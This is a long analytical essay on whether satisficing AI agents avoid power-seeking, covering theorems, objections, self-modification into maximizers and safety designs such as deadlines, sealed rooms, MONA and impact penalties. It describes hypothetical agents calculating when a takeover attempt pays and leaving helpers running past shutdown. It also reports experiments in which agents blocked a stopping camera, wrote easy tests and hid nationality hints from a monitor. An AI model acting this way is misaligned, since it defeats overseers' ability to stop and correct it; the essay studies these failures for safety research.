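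Turner and Tadepalli's theorem compares numbers of deals rather than average chances. Let A be the smaller set of outcomes and B the larger. The theorem applies if every deal that makes A likelier than B can be reshuffled in n different ways that make B likelier, and no two deals that favor A produce the same reshuffled deal. The deals favoring B then outnumber those favoring A by at least n to 1. In the top row of the table, each deal that favors shutdown gives shutdown the 10. Swapping that 10 with the utility of each other outcome in turn produces three deals that favor staying on, so n is 3 and the ratio is 18 to 6.

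### The theorem's conditions

The result requires the agent's choice to change when its utilities change, a property Turner and Tadepalli call being retargetable. Their counterexample is a "stubborn" rule that picks the same outcome whatever the utilities. The agent in the last column of the table is partly stubborn because it prefers shutdown for a reason unrelated to utility, and the easier its threshold is to meet, the more often that preference determines its choice. A satisficer can therefore escape the result if it considers modest plans first, but not if it picks evenly among acceptable plans.

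The theorem also requires every reshuffled set of utilities to count as a possible goal. If designers would only build agents that value shutdown highly, most of the 24 deals are excluded, and the theorem may no longer apply.

Having more options isn't enough, either. The larger set has to contain copies of the smaller one, so that relabeling outcomes can turn the smaller set into part of the larger. Suppose one action leads to outcome X for certain. Another offers two gambles, one with a 30% chance of Y and a 70% chance of Z, and one with the chances reversed. There are six ways to assign utilities of 1, 0.9 and 0 to X, Y and Z. A satisficer with a threshold of 0.8 takes the certain outcome in four of them, because both gambles fall short unless Y and Z have the two high values. The second action offers more options, but neither gamble is a copy of a certain outcome.

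The agent must also be able to bring about the outcomes in the larger set. Turner and Tadepalli discuss *Montezuma's Revenge*, an adventure game in which the player has to leave the first room to find most of the treasure. One well-known training method from 2015 never produces an agent that leaves the room, no matter how the designers value the items, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. Turner and Tadepalli expect better training methods to be more retargetable and eventually to produce agents that seek power over people, but they call parts of this argument speculative.

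Picking an outcome at random also differs from acting at random. A driver who turns the wheel at random soon crashes, but one who picks a random destination has to stay on the road to reach it. The result concerns agents that pick an outcome at random and can bring about whichever one they pick.

### From counting goals to predicting agents

David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, directs his main objections at the earlier theorem about optimal agents. Most of these objections also apply to the 2022 theorem, because it too relies on counting reshuffled goals.

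Thorstad (2024) argues in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* that reshuffling an agent's values reveals little about how any particular agent will behave, because an agent acts on the values it has. For example, if he meets an old lady who wants to cross the street, he values helping her at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers would make him a robber, but that doesn't mean he could easily have become one. There may also be many more crimes he could commit than good deeds, but this hardly makes him more likely to commit a crime. Thorstad adds that people want to know what will happen given the choices designers actually make, whereas the theorems assume almost nothing about designers.

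This is a strong objection to treating the 75% as a forecast. A designer who aims for ten paperclips and makes a mistake is more likely to produce an agent that values ten things shaped like paperclips than one that values a flooded workshop. Reshuffling treats both mistakes alike. But developers train goals into systems instead of writing them down, so they can't be sure their mistakes will stay small. Thorstad accepts that training can instill the wrong goals to some degree, but doubts that capable systems will get them wrong badly enough to cause a catastrophe.

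As partial support, he reports asking the language model GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly. He asked whether it would infect everyone with tumors to speed up its research, and it refused on moral grounds. How a model judges a plan in conversation is weaker evidence than which plans an agent carries out when it has a target to meet.

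Thorstad's other objection is about how outcomes are counted. He imagines replacing the single shutdown outcome with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that an agent can move between, for example by counting sheep, but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most goals favor entering it. In the toy case, splitting shutdown into four outcomes with separately assigned utilities makes seven outcomes, and the agent's average chance of staying on falls from 75% to 3/7, or about 43%.

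Thorstad argues that either agents really would enter Dreamland, which would give designers an easy way to make them safe, or a sophisticated agent would see that Dreamland's states are all much alike and value them similarly. He finds the second answer plausible. If so, however, the number of states is a poor guide to what an agent will do, and the original argument about shutdown relied on that number. The 75% figure therefore assumes that the three outcomes of staying on differ in ways that matter to the agent.

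A preference for keeping options open is also far from enough to cause a catastrophe. Thorstad points out that an agent can seek power in the theorem's sense to save whales or drink green tea. To establish that such agents threaten humanity, someone would have to show that they want power strongly enough to disempower everyone else for it. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about nation-states, which seek power but don't necessarily destroy all their competitors, partly because they may care at least modestly about the people in them. That reason for restraint doesn't apply to the ten-paperclip agent, whose goal places no value on people.

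### Random desires

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow reaches a more mixed result in *Instrumental Divergence*. He imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, with desires drawn at random from all possible desires. He finds no better than even odds that Sia will choose to promote her own survival, improve her own intelligence or acquire resources.

Part of his explanation is that a thing can be useful without being worth pursuing. Being a billionaire might help him achieve his goals, but he is unlikely to try, because he values the time it would take more than the money. If Sia's only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible, building advanced technology first would delay the milk. The paperclip agent has no deadline, so a delay matters only if it raises the risk of failure.

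Gallow does find three biases: toward leaving less to chance, toward keeping one's present desires, and toward choices that allow more choices later. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025), Southan, Ward and Semler dispute the second, arguing that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. The third resembles Turner and Tadepalli's result, but Gallow stresses that having more choices later isn't the same as surviving or gaining power, although they may coincide in particular decisions.

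But Sia is a maximizer, and Gallow's biases need not carry over to a satisficer. Suppose a coin toss decides whether each outcome has a utility of 1 or −1. A guaranteed outcome meets a threshold of 0.5 half the time, but an even gamble between two outcomes meets it only if both are worth 1, which happens a quarter of the time. If the threshold is −0.5, the guaranteed outcome still passes half the time, but the gamble passes three-quarters of the time because it fails only if both outcomes are worth −1. A high threshold therefore favors certainty, as maximizing does, while gambles are more likely to pass a low one.

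Thorstad's and Gallow's objections weaken the case that satisficers will seek power in practice, but they don't give a satisficer a reason to prefer the modest plan. Where Turner and Tadepalli's conditions hold, choosing at random among the "good enough" options is no safer on average than choosing the best one. In the toy case, the agent shut down more often only when it considered shutdown first and its threshold was low enough for more than one outcome to pass.

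## Why a satisficer may build or become a maximizer

An agent that can rewrite its own program, or write programs for other machines, can turn itself into a maximizer or build one to do its job. A threshold satisficer will accept such a plan if it is likely enough to succeed. In *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011), Stuart Armstrong argued that people should therefore assume satisficers are as likely to be dangerous as maximizers, unless their programs contain extremely good rules against doing this.

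### Armstrong's inequality

Armstrong compares two agents that have the same utility function U but different ways of choosing. His claim is:

E[U | a maximizer of U does the job] ≥ E[U | a satisficer does the job]

At each decision, the maximizer takes the option with the highest expected U, while the satisficer sometimes takes a lower one. So if the ten-paperclip agent has a 0.96 chance of success by carrying on as it is, it would have at least a 0.96 chance after turning itself into a maximizer. This means that whenever staying the same meets a threshold of 0.95, changing meets it too. Changing can also meet the threshold when staying the same doesn't, for example if staying gives a 0.93 chance and changing gives 0.97.

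Armstrong makes an exception for cases where other agents might penalize an agent specifically for being a maximizer. If the owner inspects the program and has a 10% chance of catching and switching off a maximizer before it finishes, becoming one gives at most a 90% chance of success, which doesn't meet the threshold. The inequality also assumes that the rewrite works and has no drawbacks. A botched rewrite could leave the agent with a program that doesn't run, and a maximizer that compared every plan could miss a deadline.

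The inequality shows only that the rewrite is an acceptable plan. Armstrong expects the agent to choose it because it may be easy. If the strategy that would meet the threshold is complicated and self-rewriting is simple, the agent can save effort by becoming a maximizer first and working out the strategy afterwards. A satisficer that considers easy plans first would then find the rewrite early.

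How much trouble a satisficer saves by building or becoming a maximizer depends on the task. Making ten paperclips is simple for an agent with a wire-bending machine. Curing a disease might take millions of steps, and an agent can be confident that a better planner would find them without knowing what they are, much as a beginner can be sure of losing to a chess program without knowing which moves it will play. The argument is therefore strongest for the hard tasks that people want powerful AI to do.

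### Sally's game show

A commenter called BruceyB describes a case in which a satisficer can't meet its threshold unless it changes. Sally the Satisficer wants an expected utility of at least 9, where each paperclip is worth 1. She appears on a game show that starts with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and if she refuses those, he offers her 10. Sally knows the rules and can predict that she will accept the 9 paperclips, because they meet her threshold, and so never get the 10.

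Before the toss, she works out what to expect:

- If she stays a satisficer, she expects ½ × 8 + ½ × 9 = 8.5 paperclips.
- If she becomes a maximizer, she expects ½ × 8 + ½ × 10 = 9 paperclips.

Sally rewrites herself as a maximizer because nothing else meets her threshold, which she applies afresh at each decision. Before the toss, she needs a possible 10 to make up for a possible 8. Once she has won, the 8 no longer matters and she would accept a 9, so she has to change herself before the toss, while she still has a reason to.

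The example works only for thresholds above 8.5 and no higher than 9, as the table shows.

| Threshold | What Sally takes if she wins | Expected paperclips if she stays a satisficer | Expected paperclips if she becomes a maximizer | What meets the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 9 | 8.5 | 9 | Both |
| 8.5 | 9 | 8.5 | 9 | Both |
| 9 | 9 | 8.5 | 9 | Only becoming a maximizer |
| 9.5 | 10 | 9 | 9 | Neither |

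Sally has to change in BruceyB's example, but she doesn't have to become a maximizer. She can remain a satisficer and raise her own threshold to 10 for the length of the show. She would then refuse the 9 and take the 10, which also gives her an expected 9 paperclips. Armstrong therefore went too far when he added a note to his post saying that becoming a maximizer is the only good strategy in this example.

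Another commenter replied that Sally doesn't need to rewrite herself if she chooses a whole strategy in advance and sticks to it. "Take the 9" has an expected value of 8.5, and "refuse the 9 and take the 10" has an expected value of 9, so she picks the second and carries it out if she wins. Under updateless decision theory, an agent should choose a strategy this way and follow it whatever the agent learns later.

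This reply removes the rewrite but leaves the behavior the same. Armstrong took it to mean that such a satisficer would already act like a maximizer in many situations. He added that if the satisficer wasn't sure it could work out all the right strategies in advance, it might become a maximizer as a precaution. The commenter noted one remaining difference, that the agent can still use its original tie-breaking rule when several strategies meet the threshold. With a threshold of 8.5, for example, both of Sally's strategies pass and she is free to take the 9.

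### Does a satisficer want to change?

Outside cases like Sally's, the word "want" in Armstrong's title is too strong. One commenter asked why an agent whose expected utility is already high enough wouldn't be satisfied to remain a satisficer. Armstrong answered that becoming a maximizer meets the threshold, while staying a satisficer might not, because an agent content merely to stay as it is would never get anything done. But an agent can stay a satisficer and also act. The ten-paperclip agent can compare "become a maximizer" with "stay as I am and bend wire", and if both pass, the threshold gives it no reason to prefer either.

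A designer could break such ties in favor of staying the same. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) presents Hibbard's proposition that an optimal agent with unlimited resources never modifies itself if it does so only for a strict increase in value. For a satisficer, the effect of this rule depends on how the designer measures value. If value means E[U], a maximizer with a 0.9999 chance of making ten paperclips is a strict improvement on a satisficer with a 0.96 chance, so the rule permits the change. If value means min(E[U], 0.95), both score 0.95 and the agent stays as it is. Sally would change on either measure, since 9 is more than 8.5.

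Armstrong also tried to design an agent that has to keep its expected utility above the threshold in future, but couldn't get it to work. Once the agent reached the threshold, it would blind itself or turn itself off, because an agent that receives no new information never has to lower its estimate.

Several objections to Armstrong's argument depend on a different definition of satisficing. A capped maximizer with a utility of min(paperclips, 9) counts Sally's 10 paperclips as 9, so it expects 8.5 either way and gains nothing by removing its cap. Removing the cap could hurt it, because an uncapped maximizer would take long shots that the capped one refuses. Another commenter defines a satisficer as an agent whose utility is the number of paperclips minus a penalty for the effort of working out what to do, which gives it a reason to avoid a full search. Armstrong replied that the capped agent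 is already a maximizer, and the same is true of the agent with the effort penalty. He and his critic agreed about how each design would behave and disagreed only about which one to call a satisficer.

Armstrong's critic suggested that an agent with several targets might be safer, because maximizing one could ruin another. If an agent has to make ten paperclips and ten pins, becoming a paperclip maximizer would use up the wire for the pins. Armstrong replied that the agent can combine its targets into a single utility, such as the smaller of the two surpluses, and maximize that. The critic accepted the formula but argued that the more things a combined goal includes, the harder it is to satisfy them all while ruining something it leaves out.

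A goal that penalizes overshooting gives the agent a reason not to become a paperclip maximizer. If the goal is exactly nine paperclips, a successor that makes as many as possible would fail. But as another commenter pointed out, an agent with this goal is already a maximizer, so it is prone to the verification loop.

In *Not all non maximisers become maximisers*, Armstrong applied the upper limit to the average instead. His "doubly bounded satisficer" accepts a plan only if its expected utility lies between two bounds, q and r. In general it won't turn itself into a maximizer of U, because that might take the average above r. In one of his examples, the agent sees two random numbers between 0 and 1 and picks one, which becomes its utility. Picking at random gives an average of 1/2, and always picking the larger gives 2/3. The agent can pick at random if the bounds are just below and just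 above 1/2, but if they are just below and just above 2/3, it has to behave almost exactly like a maximizer. The upper bound restrains the agent only if that bound is below the best average the agent could achieve.

### Approving of itself without being stable

In *Reflective stability*, Yudkowsky calls an agent reflectively stable in some respect if, when it can choose how to build a successor or change its own code, it chooses only designs that think as it does in that respect. A paperclip maximizer is stable in caring only about paperclips, because a successor that cared about pins would make fewer paperclips. Stability can be unwelcome, because it also makes a bad goal last.

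A threshold satisficer meets a weaker condition called reflective consistency. It approves of building another satisficer because it expects that satisficer to reach the threshold. But it isn't stable, because it may approve of building a maximizer for the same reason. Armstrong doubts that satisficers are even consistent, since they sometimes prefer to become maximizers. Sally's case shows how both views can be right, because she can approve of a satisficer with a threshold of 10 but not one with her own threshold of 9.

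A satisficer's change into a maximizer is hard to reverse, because a maximizer has no reason to change back if that would lower its expected utility. Even a small chance of changing can therefore add up. If a satisficer has a 1% chance of choosing a maximizer each time it redesigns itself, the chance that it has become one after a hundred redesigns is about 63%. The 1% is invented, and a rule that breaks ties in favor of staying the same could reduce it to zero.

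Research on self-modifying agents supports the idea that tolerating slightly worse choices lets an agent drift. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, concluded that the ability to self-modify is harmless if and only if the agent anticipates the consequences of a modification and judges them by its current utility function. Their analysis assumes an agent that always takes the best action. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, studied what happens if the agent's choices can fall short of the best by up to a small amount ε. The agent receives between 0 and 1 unit of utility at each step, and discounts the future by multiplying utility by a factor γ for every step of delay. In the worst case, its loss by step t, up to a constant factor, is

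min(ε / γᵗ⁻¹, 1 / (1 − γ))

With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, the agent can obtain at most 10 units of utility from any point onward. The formula gives a loss of 0.01 at the first step, about 0.1 by step 23, and the full 10 by step 67. The loss can grow because the agent discounts future losses. Losing 1 unit of utility 44 steps from now counts as a loss of less than 0.01 today, so an agent that tolerates a loss of 0.01 also tolerates a modification with that effect.

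This is a worst-case bound, and Tětek and colleagues stress that not every such agent would do so poorly. They assume that the agent can modify itself without restriction and that no human corrects it. Their agent also differs from a threshold satisficer, because it accepts anything close to the best plan instead of anything above a fixed level. It could turn into many kinds of agent, not only a maximizer. But in both designs, the loose standard that the agent applies to its actions also applies to changes it makes to itself. *Embedded Agency* (2019) raises a similar doubt about quantilizers, agents that pick at random from the best-scoring fraction of a trusted range of actions.

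### Helpers that keep running

An agent that is prevented from editing its own program can still build a separate maximizer. A machine it builds could also be dangerous without being a maximizer. One commenter on Armstrong's 2011 post gives the example of a machine that makes paperclips and copies of itself.

An agent that must have at least ten paperclips by one o'clock could build a helper whose utility is the number of paperclips, with no cap. The helper makes ten within a minute. The agent's plan has the same chance of success whether or not it includes switching the helper off afterwards. Switching it off is an extra step that the threshold doesn't require, so an agent that considers easy plans first is likely to leave the helper running. At one o'clock the agent has met its target and halts, but the helper keeps looking for wire to make more paperclips.

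If the goal is to have exactly ten, the agent has a reason to control its helper. It could give the helper the same goal, but a helper that maximizes its chance of having exactly ten might never stop checking the count.

Tyler's 2009 essay *Stopping Superintelligence* describes people who tell a machine to turn itself off and then face "an army of its minions and hired help" still doing its work. Armstrong calls this the subagent problem. In *The subagent problem is really hard*, he points out that an AI with limited computing can create another AI without that limit, as long as creating it takes few enough computer cycles. Even an AI that wants to shut itself down has no reason to shut down its subagents.

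Designers could forbid the AI from creating helpers, but they would have to define a helper. Armstrong asks whether the definition should include a corporation, an employee, or a thousand pieces of code that sit on different computers and occasionally communicate. The best definition he found is an intelligence that plans and reacts to events, for example by diverting a meteor headed for Earth. But he writes in *Tackling the subagent problem* that an imperfect definition gives the AI an excuse to create a helper that falls outside it. An AI that knew this definition could build helpers that don't react in the ways it describes.

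Tyler is more optimistic and thinks that building a machine that switches itself off is reasonably tractable. He suggests that it should treat the machines it builds as part of its own body and switch them off too, and that it should keep track of its subcontractors and tell them to stop. Before shutting down, it would enter a quiet state in which its utility depends on *not* doing what earned it utility before, which would encourage it to call off its helpers. But Tyler assumes that engineers can give a system any utility function they choose, and his machine still needs to recognize its helpers. Armstrong puts more hope in limiting an AI's influence on the world by any route, including through helpers. But if the definition of influence has a gap, the helpers could still exploit it.

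### Laziness as a disposition

Yudkowsky and Soares apply the argument about delegation to AIs that are lazy by disposition. They write that "satisficing AIs aren't a stable equilibrium." In *Can we just make it lazy?*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, they ask readers to imagine a very lazy person who sees an easy way to create a harder-working mind and hand over all their work to it. Such a person seems safe until they do this. Yudkowsky and Soares add that a lazy AI wouldn't mind "curing" itself of laziness if that took little effort.

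The example covers two kinds of laziness. An agent that hates work has a reason to delegate whenever building a helper takes less work than doing the job. Bending wire into ten paperclips is surely less work than designing a new mind, but designing the mind might be less work than curing cancer directly. An agent that merely stops when the job is done has no such reason to delegate, but it may find delegating just as acceptable as doing the work itself. A designer could make the work-hating agent count its helper's work as its own, so that delegating saves it no work, but this again requires a definition of a helper.

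On If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares also distinguish being lazy from being easily satisfied. They ask people who say they have no vast ambitions whether a friendly genie that grants wishes without unwelcome surprises could persuade them to consider wiping out malaria. Anyone who says yes had been held back by the effort rather than by a lack of desires. This distinction matters for an AI with many unmet desires. The ten-paperclip agent, if it is a threshold satisficer, would have nothing to ask the genie for once it was sure enough of its paperclips.

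Someone can be lazy in the ordinary sense and still build a hard-working servant. Yudkowsky and Soares go further and predict that training would produce only a "surface patch" of laziness. They accept that gradient descent, the standard way to adjust a neural network's parameters in training, could produce a model that talks like a lazy person and turns down some invitations to build dangerous servants. But they doubt that its laziness would survive as it modified itself, and they think it would probably at some point want to build an AI that wasn't lazy. The story of the lazy person doesn't establish their prediction, because training might also instill a dislike of building servants.

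The February 2026 forum post *What concrete mechanisms could lead to AI models having open-ended goals?* disagrees, claiming that current models are satisficers and that no empirical evidence so far supports the fear that an agent would maximize to remove uncertainty. The post offers no data. One commenter replies that current models stop mostly because their abilities are limited, such as by trouble handling long contexts, and expects more capable models with the same values to maximize.

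### Can the satisficer trust its helper?

Salib doubts that AIs will improve themselves, because it is hard for an AI to control its successor's goals. This difficulty is also a reason against building a harder-working helper. He imagines a paperclip-making AI, AI1, that creates a more capable one, AI2. If AI1 values only the paperclips it makes itself, and AI2 has a copy of this goal, then AI2 values only the paperclips AI2 makes, and the two compete for the same metal.

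Training AI2 on the same reward as AI1 doesn't guarantee that they will value the same things, because either may learn to value something that was only correlated with the reward, as the apple collector did with shields. AI1 might value bending metal into paperclip shapes, while AI2 finds that casting is faster and comes to value casting. If AI1 understands this risk, it has a reason not to build AI2.

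A high threshold gives the agent more reason not to delegate. If the ten-paperclip agent thinks there is a 10% chance that a helper will ignore its order and leave it without paperclips, delegating has at most a 90% chance of success. An agent with a 95% threshold rejects the plan, while one with an 80% threshold can accept it.

Salib's argument is weaker for an agent with a finite target. His AI1's goal is to keep making paperclips, which it couldn't do if a successor took all the metal. An agent that has to make ten paperclips needs its helper to behave only until the tenth is finished. If the helper then pursues its own goal, the agent has still met its target, so the helper's later behavior matters only if the ten paperclips have to last.

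The risk also depends on how the agent changes itself. If its program contains a line telling it to take the first plan above 0.95, it could change that line to "take the best plan" without touching its utility function, and Salib's worry about new goals would hardly apply. In a trained neural network, though, the learned goals are spread across billions of parameters, so a change might require further training, which would bring back that risk. Copying avoids retraining, and Salib accepts that exact copies would have identical goals, although they might compete if those goals refer to the AI itself. A copy of a satisficer has the same threshold, so an agent that needs help can copy itself without creating a maximizer.

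Salib expects an AI's restraint to depend on the order in which it gains three abilities: improving itself, recognizing the risk of doing so, and aligning an improved system with its own goals. He thinks recognizing the risk is the easiest and alignment the hardest, so an AI would probably see the danger before it could improve itself and then hold back until it had solved alignment. If it could improve itself first, it would do so until it saw the danger, and then pause. If it learned to align its successors before it saw the danger, it would have no reason to pause. A satisficer's caution would also end once it could reliably give a maximizer its own goal, because building one would then meet the satisficer's threshold again.

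## Deadlines, effort limits and shutdown as the goal

Capping an agent's utility or lowering its standards doesn't limit how long it works, how many resources it uses or what it leaves running. A designer can try to limit these directly, and the simplest place to start is a deadline.

### Goals that expire

The verification loop continues only while the agent can still raise its chance of success. Suppose its utility is 1 if exactly ten good paperclips exist at one o'clock, and 0 otherwise. At one minute past one, a count could still reveal a mistake, but no repair could change what existed at one, so counting adds nothing to expected utility. The deadline therefore limits how long the agent can gain by working, in addition to the target's limit on how much it has to make. Goldstein and Pamela Robinson suggest that goals with a fixed date may be particularly immune to the loop, which they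 call entrenchment.

A vaguer time limit doesn't have this effect. Gallow's agent Sia, who has to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible, has good reason to hurry, but after the delivery she may still doubt that the milk arrived. If it didn't, she does better to bring it now than later. Suppose the value of the milk halves with every hour of delay. Replacing a missing quart after one hour recovers half the value, and after ten hours about a thousandth. Her reason to check shrinks but never disappears, so if she has no reason not to check, she keeps checking. If she had been told to bring the milk within ten minutes, she would have no reason to check once the ten minutes were up.

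Goldstein and Robinson point out that even a fixed deadline leaves a small gap, because an agent can be unsure what time it is. At two o'clock, the paperclip agent might still see a one-in-a-million chance that its clock is wrong and the deadline hasn't passed. A repair that would have added 0.009 to its chance of success at noon would then add 0.000000009. A maximizer would still check if there were no penalty for checking, but a tiny penalty would be enough to stop it.

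A designer could also set a series of deadlines, for example by ordering ten paperclips every year. As in the earlier example of a daily order, later batches give the agent more reason to avoid provoking people but also more reason to keep running. Suppose nineteen batches remain after this year's, and there is a one-in-a-million chance that the agent has miscounted. Seizing a power station to run more checks would add at most 0.000001 batches this year on average. If the attempt has a 1% chance of provoking people to switch the agent off for good, the agent would lose 0.19 later batches on average, so it leaves the power station alone.

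But the same agent may have a different reason to seize the power station. Suppose it has to make twenty batches, one a year, and each year there is a 1% chance that people will switch it off permanently before that year's batch is ready. If it doesn't attempt a takeover, it can expect to make about 18 batches. If a successful takeover would remove this risk and a failed one would leave it with no batches, the attempt is worth making when its chance of success is above about 90%. An agent with only one batch to make would need a chance above 99%.

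### The cauldron at one o'clock

Arbital gives the broomstick a deadline of 1 p.m. to fill its cauldron. The deadline doesn't limit effort, so the broomstick still works as hard as it can until then.

A deadline rules out plans that take too long. An agent that works at human speed can't build an inspection laboratory in an hour. A faster agent might, so the protection weakens as agents become more capable. A deadline can also encourage an agent to use more resources at once. An agent with a year could keep recounting its paperclips with the same camera, but one with only an hour gains more by acquiring sixty cameras and using them together.

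After one o'clock, nothing the broomstick does affects its utility. Arbital points out that it could go on to destroy the world, since the goal doesn't forbid this. The goal also gives it no reason to do so, so a designer can simply add a rule that the agent halts whenever no other action scores higher. This rule fails inside a verification loop, where another check always scores slightly higher, but it works after the deadline, when every action scores the same. The agent's doubt about the clock would have to be small enough for it to ignore, or the designer would have to round off tiny differences in expected utility.

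The rule has no effect on what the agent started before one, such as a flood or a helper that is still collecting wire.

### Rewards that end with the episode

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2020) combines a time limit with a physical barrier. Its agent, BoMAI, runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It works in episodes of a fixed number of steps and chooses actions only for the reward it expects in the current episode. If the operator leaves the room, the episode ends. BoMAI can't affect the outside world until the door opens, and by then it has received all of the episode's reward, so seizing a power station, for example, would gain it nothing.

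Unlike the 1 p.m. deadline, the sealed room limits what the agent can do before time runs out. But BoMAI has to learn how its reward works, and it could come to believe that its reward depends on events outside the room. To prevent this, Cohen and colleagues make it plan with the single most probable model of its surroundings, and they treat models that need more memory as less probable. They assume that a model that wrongly links reward to the outside world needs more memory than a correct model that predicts the agent's experience equally well. They prove that, if the penalty on memory is severe enough, BoMAI will probably reach a point after which it plans only with harmless models.

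The proof doesn't establish how soon this happens, and Cohen and colleagues offer only informal reasons to trust BoMAI before then. They expect it to learn early that opening the door ends the reward, well before it knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans there. To support the memory assumption, they report that more successful programs on a public leaderboard used more memory in larger environments. BoMAI needs far too much computation to run on a real machine.

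The reward inside the room is also still a proxy for what the operator wants. If the operator asks for the design of a paperclip machine, BoMAI is rewarded for a design that convinces the operator, whether or not it works. Cohen and colleagues regard this as a failure that people can study and correct, for example by asking in a later episode for the best argument against the design.

Cohen and colleagues take threats more seriously. BoMAI could threaten to damage the outside world unless it got a high reward, and it would have no reason to call off the threat, since it doesn't care what happens outside. They answer that BoMAI can act outside only through the operator, who can defeat the threat by leaving the room and doing nothing. That is a good answer to an open threat, but it means giving up whatever useful work the operator came for, such as carrying out plans for a machine.

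### Training with a shorter horizon

Developers can also shorten the time horizon during training. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with rewards that come later, so a system can learn to spend its early steps weakening a check that it will face at the end. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, remove this incentive by rewarding each action as soon as the system takes it. The reward has two parts, an immediate reward and an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The system learns to choose the action a that maximizes

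r_immediate(a) + r_approval(a)

The system can still learn to prepare for the future, but only in ways that look sensible to the overseer.

In one of the three experiments, the agent can disable its own stopping rule. It moves around a small grid with two blocks and a hole, gaining 1 point for each block it pushes into the hole and losing 0.01 for every step. A camera monitors the hole, and the episode ends when it detects a block going in. Agents that planned far enough ahead learned to block the camera's view and then push in both blocks, which increases their total reward as long as the second block takes fewer than 100 extra steps. The agent that considered only its next reward pushed in one block and let the episode end. Its approval scores came from a policy that did the same, so blocking the camera brought it no extra reward.

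The other two experiments used the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash on two-step tasks. In one, the model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Ordinary training taught it to write tests that were correct but too easy, so its programs passed them but did badly on a separate set of better tests. With MONA, the model scored lower on its own tests but higher on the separate ones.

In the other, the model rewrote loan applications without mentioning nationality, then decided on each loan from the rewritten text alone. Farquhar and colleagues had made up the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer. Under ordinary training, but not under MONA, the model learned to hint at nationality through the tone of its summaries without alerting a monitor that checked for any mention of it.

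MONA's protection depends on the overseer judging a plan by how it looks in advance. When Farquhar and colleagues instead based approval on the score a fixed copy of the model got by finishing the loan task, the hints about nationality came back. MONA also can't prevent a cheat that takes only one step, such as a program that lists the answers to its tests. And it gives up good plans that people wouldn't recognize as good. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by the Go program AlphaGo that experts took for a blunder but that turned out to be brilliant. They don't recommend MONA for today's systems.

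A short horizon doesn't make an agent stop, either. A paperclip agent trained with MONA would stop at ten if its overseer rated stopping above counting again. If the overseer always thought another count deserved a little approval, the agent would learn the verification loop of endless recounting. But MONA would remove the training incentive to prepare for that loop in ways the overseer doesn't understand, such as acquiring equipment whose purpose is unclear.

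### Charging for impact

Time is only one of the things an agent can use up. Yudkowsky's impact penalty for the broomstick is one case of a general formula:

score = U − λ × impact

Here λ sets the weight of the penalty. An effort penalty works the same way, with electricity or computing time in place of impact. The earlier calculation for checking showed that even a tiny penalty can end a verification loop, provided it applies to what the agent actually uses. The difficulty with impact is deciding what to measure.

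In *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, Armstrong and Levinstein (2017) hope that a low-impact AI could safely pursue goals that would otherwise be dangerous, such as making paperclips, without being given a list of everything it must not harm. They suggest that an action has a low impact if the difference it makes disappears into a chaotic, unpredictable process. A puff of air from the machine that bends wire into paperclips would then have a low impact, even if it led to different weather a year later. But a very capable AI may be able to predict such a process better than people can, and might be able to steer it.

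Armstrong and Levinstein's penalty could also make the AI useless, since making ten paperclips is itself an impact. They therefore suggest deliberate loopholes for the specific effects people want. In *Low-impact agency*, Naiff and Goel (2023) describe the aim as an AI that completes its task and does nothing else, but they find "nothing else" hard to express formally.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, avoid having to describe the state of the whole world. They measure how much an action changes the agent's ability to achieve a set of other goals, called auxiliary goals. In the form given in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026), the penalty compares each action a with a baseline action a₀, such as doing nothing:

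penalty = λ × Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, a₀)| / Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, a₀)

Qᵢ(s, a) is how well the agent could do on auxiliary goal i if it took action a in situation s and then pursued that goal as well as possible. The vertical bars mean that gains count as well as losses. The agent is penalized for flooding the workshop, because it could no longer make pins there, and also for seizing a factory, because it could then make far more.

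The table applies the same calculation to whole plans for making ten paperclips. The auxiliary goals are making pins and heating the workshop, and the figures are again invented. "Change" is the total change in what the agent could achieve on these two goals, divided by what it could achieve after doing nothing.

| Plan | Chance of ten paperclips | Change | Score, λ = 0.001 | Score, λ = 0.1 | Score, λ = 1 | Score, λ = 20 |
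|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | **0** |
| Make ten, count once | 0.96 | 0.05 | 0.95995 | 0.955 | **0.91** | −0.04 |
| Make ten, recount and replace | 0.99 | 0.15 | 0.98985 | **0.975** | 0.84 | −2.01 |
| Make ten, build a laboratory | 0.9999 | 2.5 | **0.9974** | 0.7499 | −1.5001 | −49.0001 |

The agent builds the laboratory when λ is 0.001 and makes no paperclips when λ is 20. Between these values it chooses a modest plan, which neither a cap nor a threshold could make it prefer.

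Designers don't need to choose the auxiliary goals with much care. According to *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), the method produced cautious but effective behavior even when the goals were random. This is probably because many goals depend on the same resources and freedom to act, so preserving the ability to pursue some often preserves the ability to pursue others. The evidence comes from small grid worlds.

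Choosing λ is harder. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* adjusts it while the system runs, in a way that guarantees a limit on how often bad outcomes occur in the long run. A limit on frequency suits mistakes that people can notice and survive, but it is little help if a single mistake could be irreversible.

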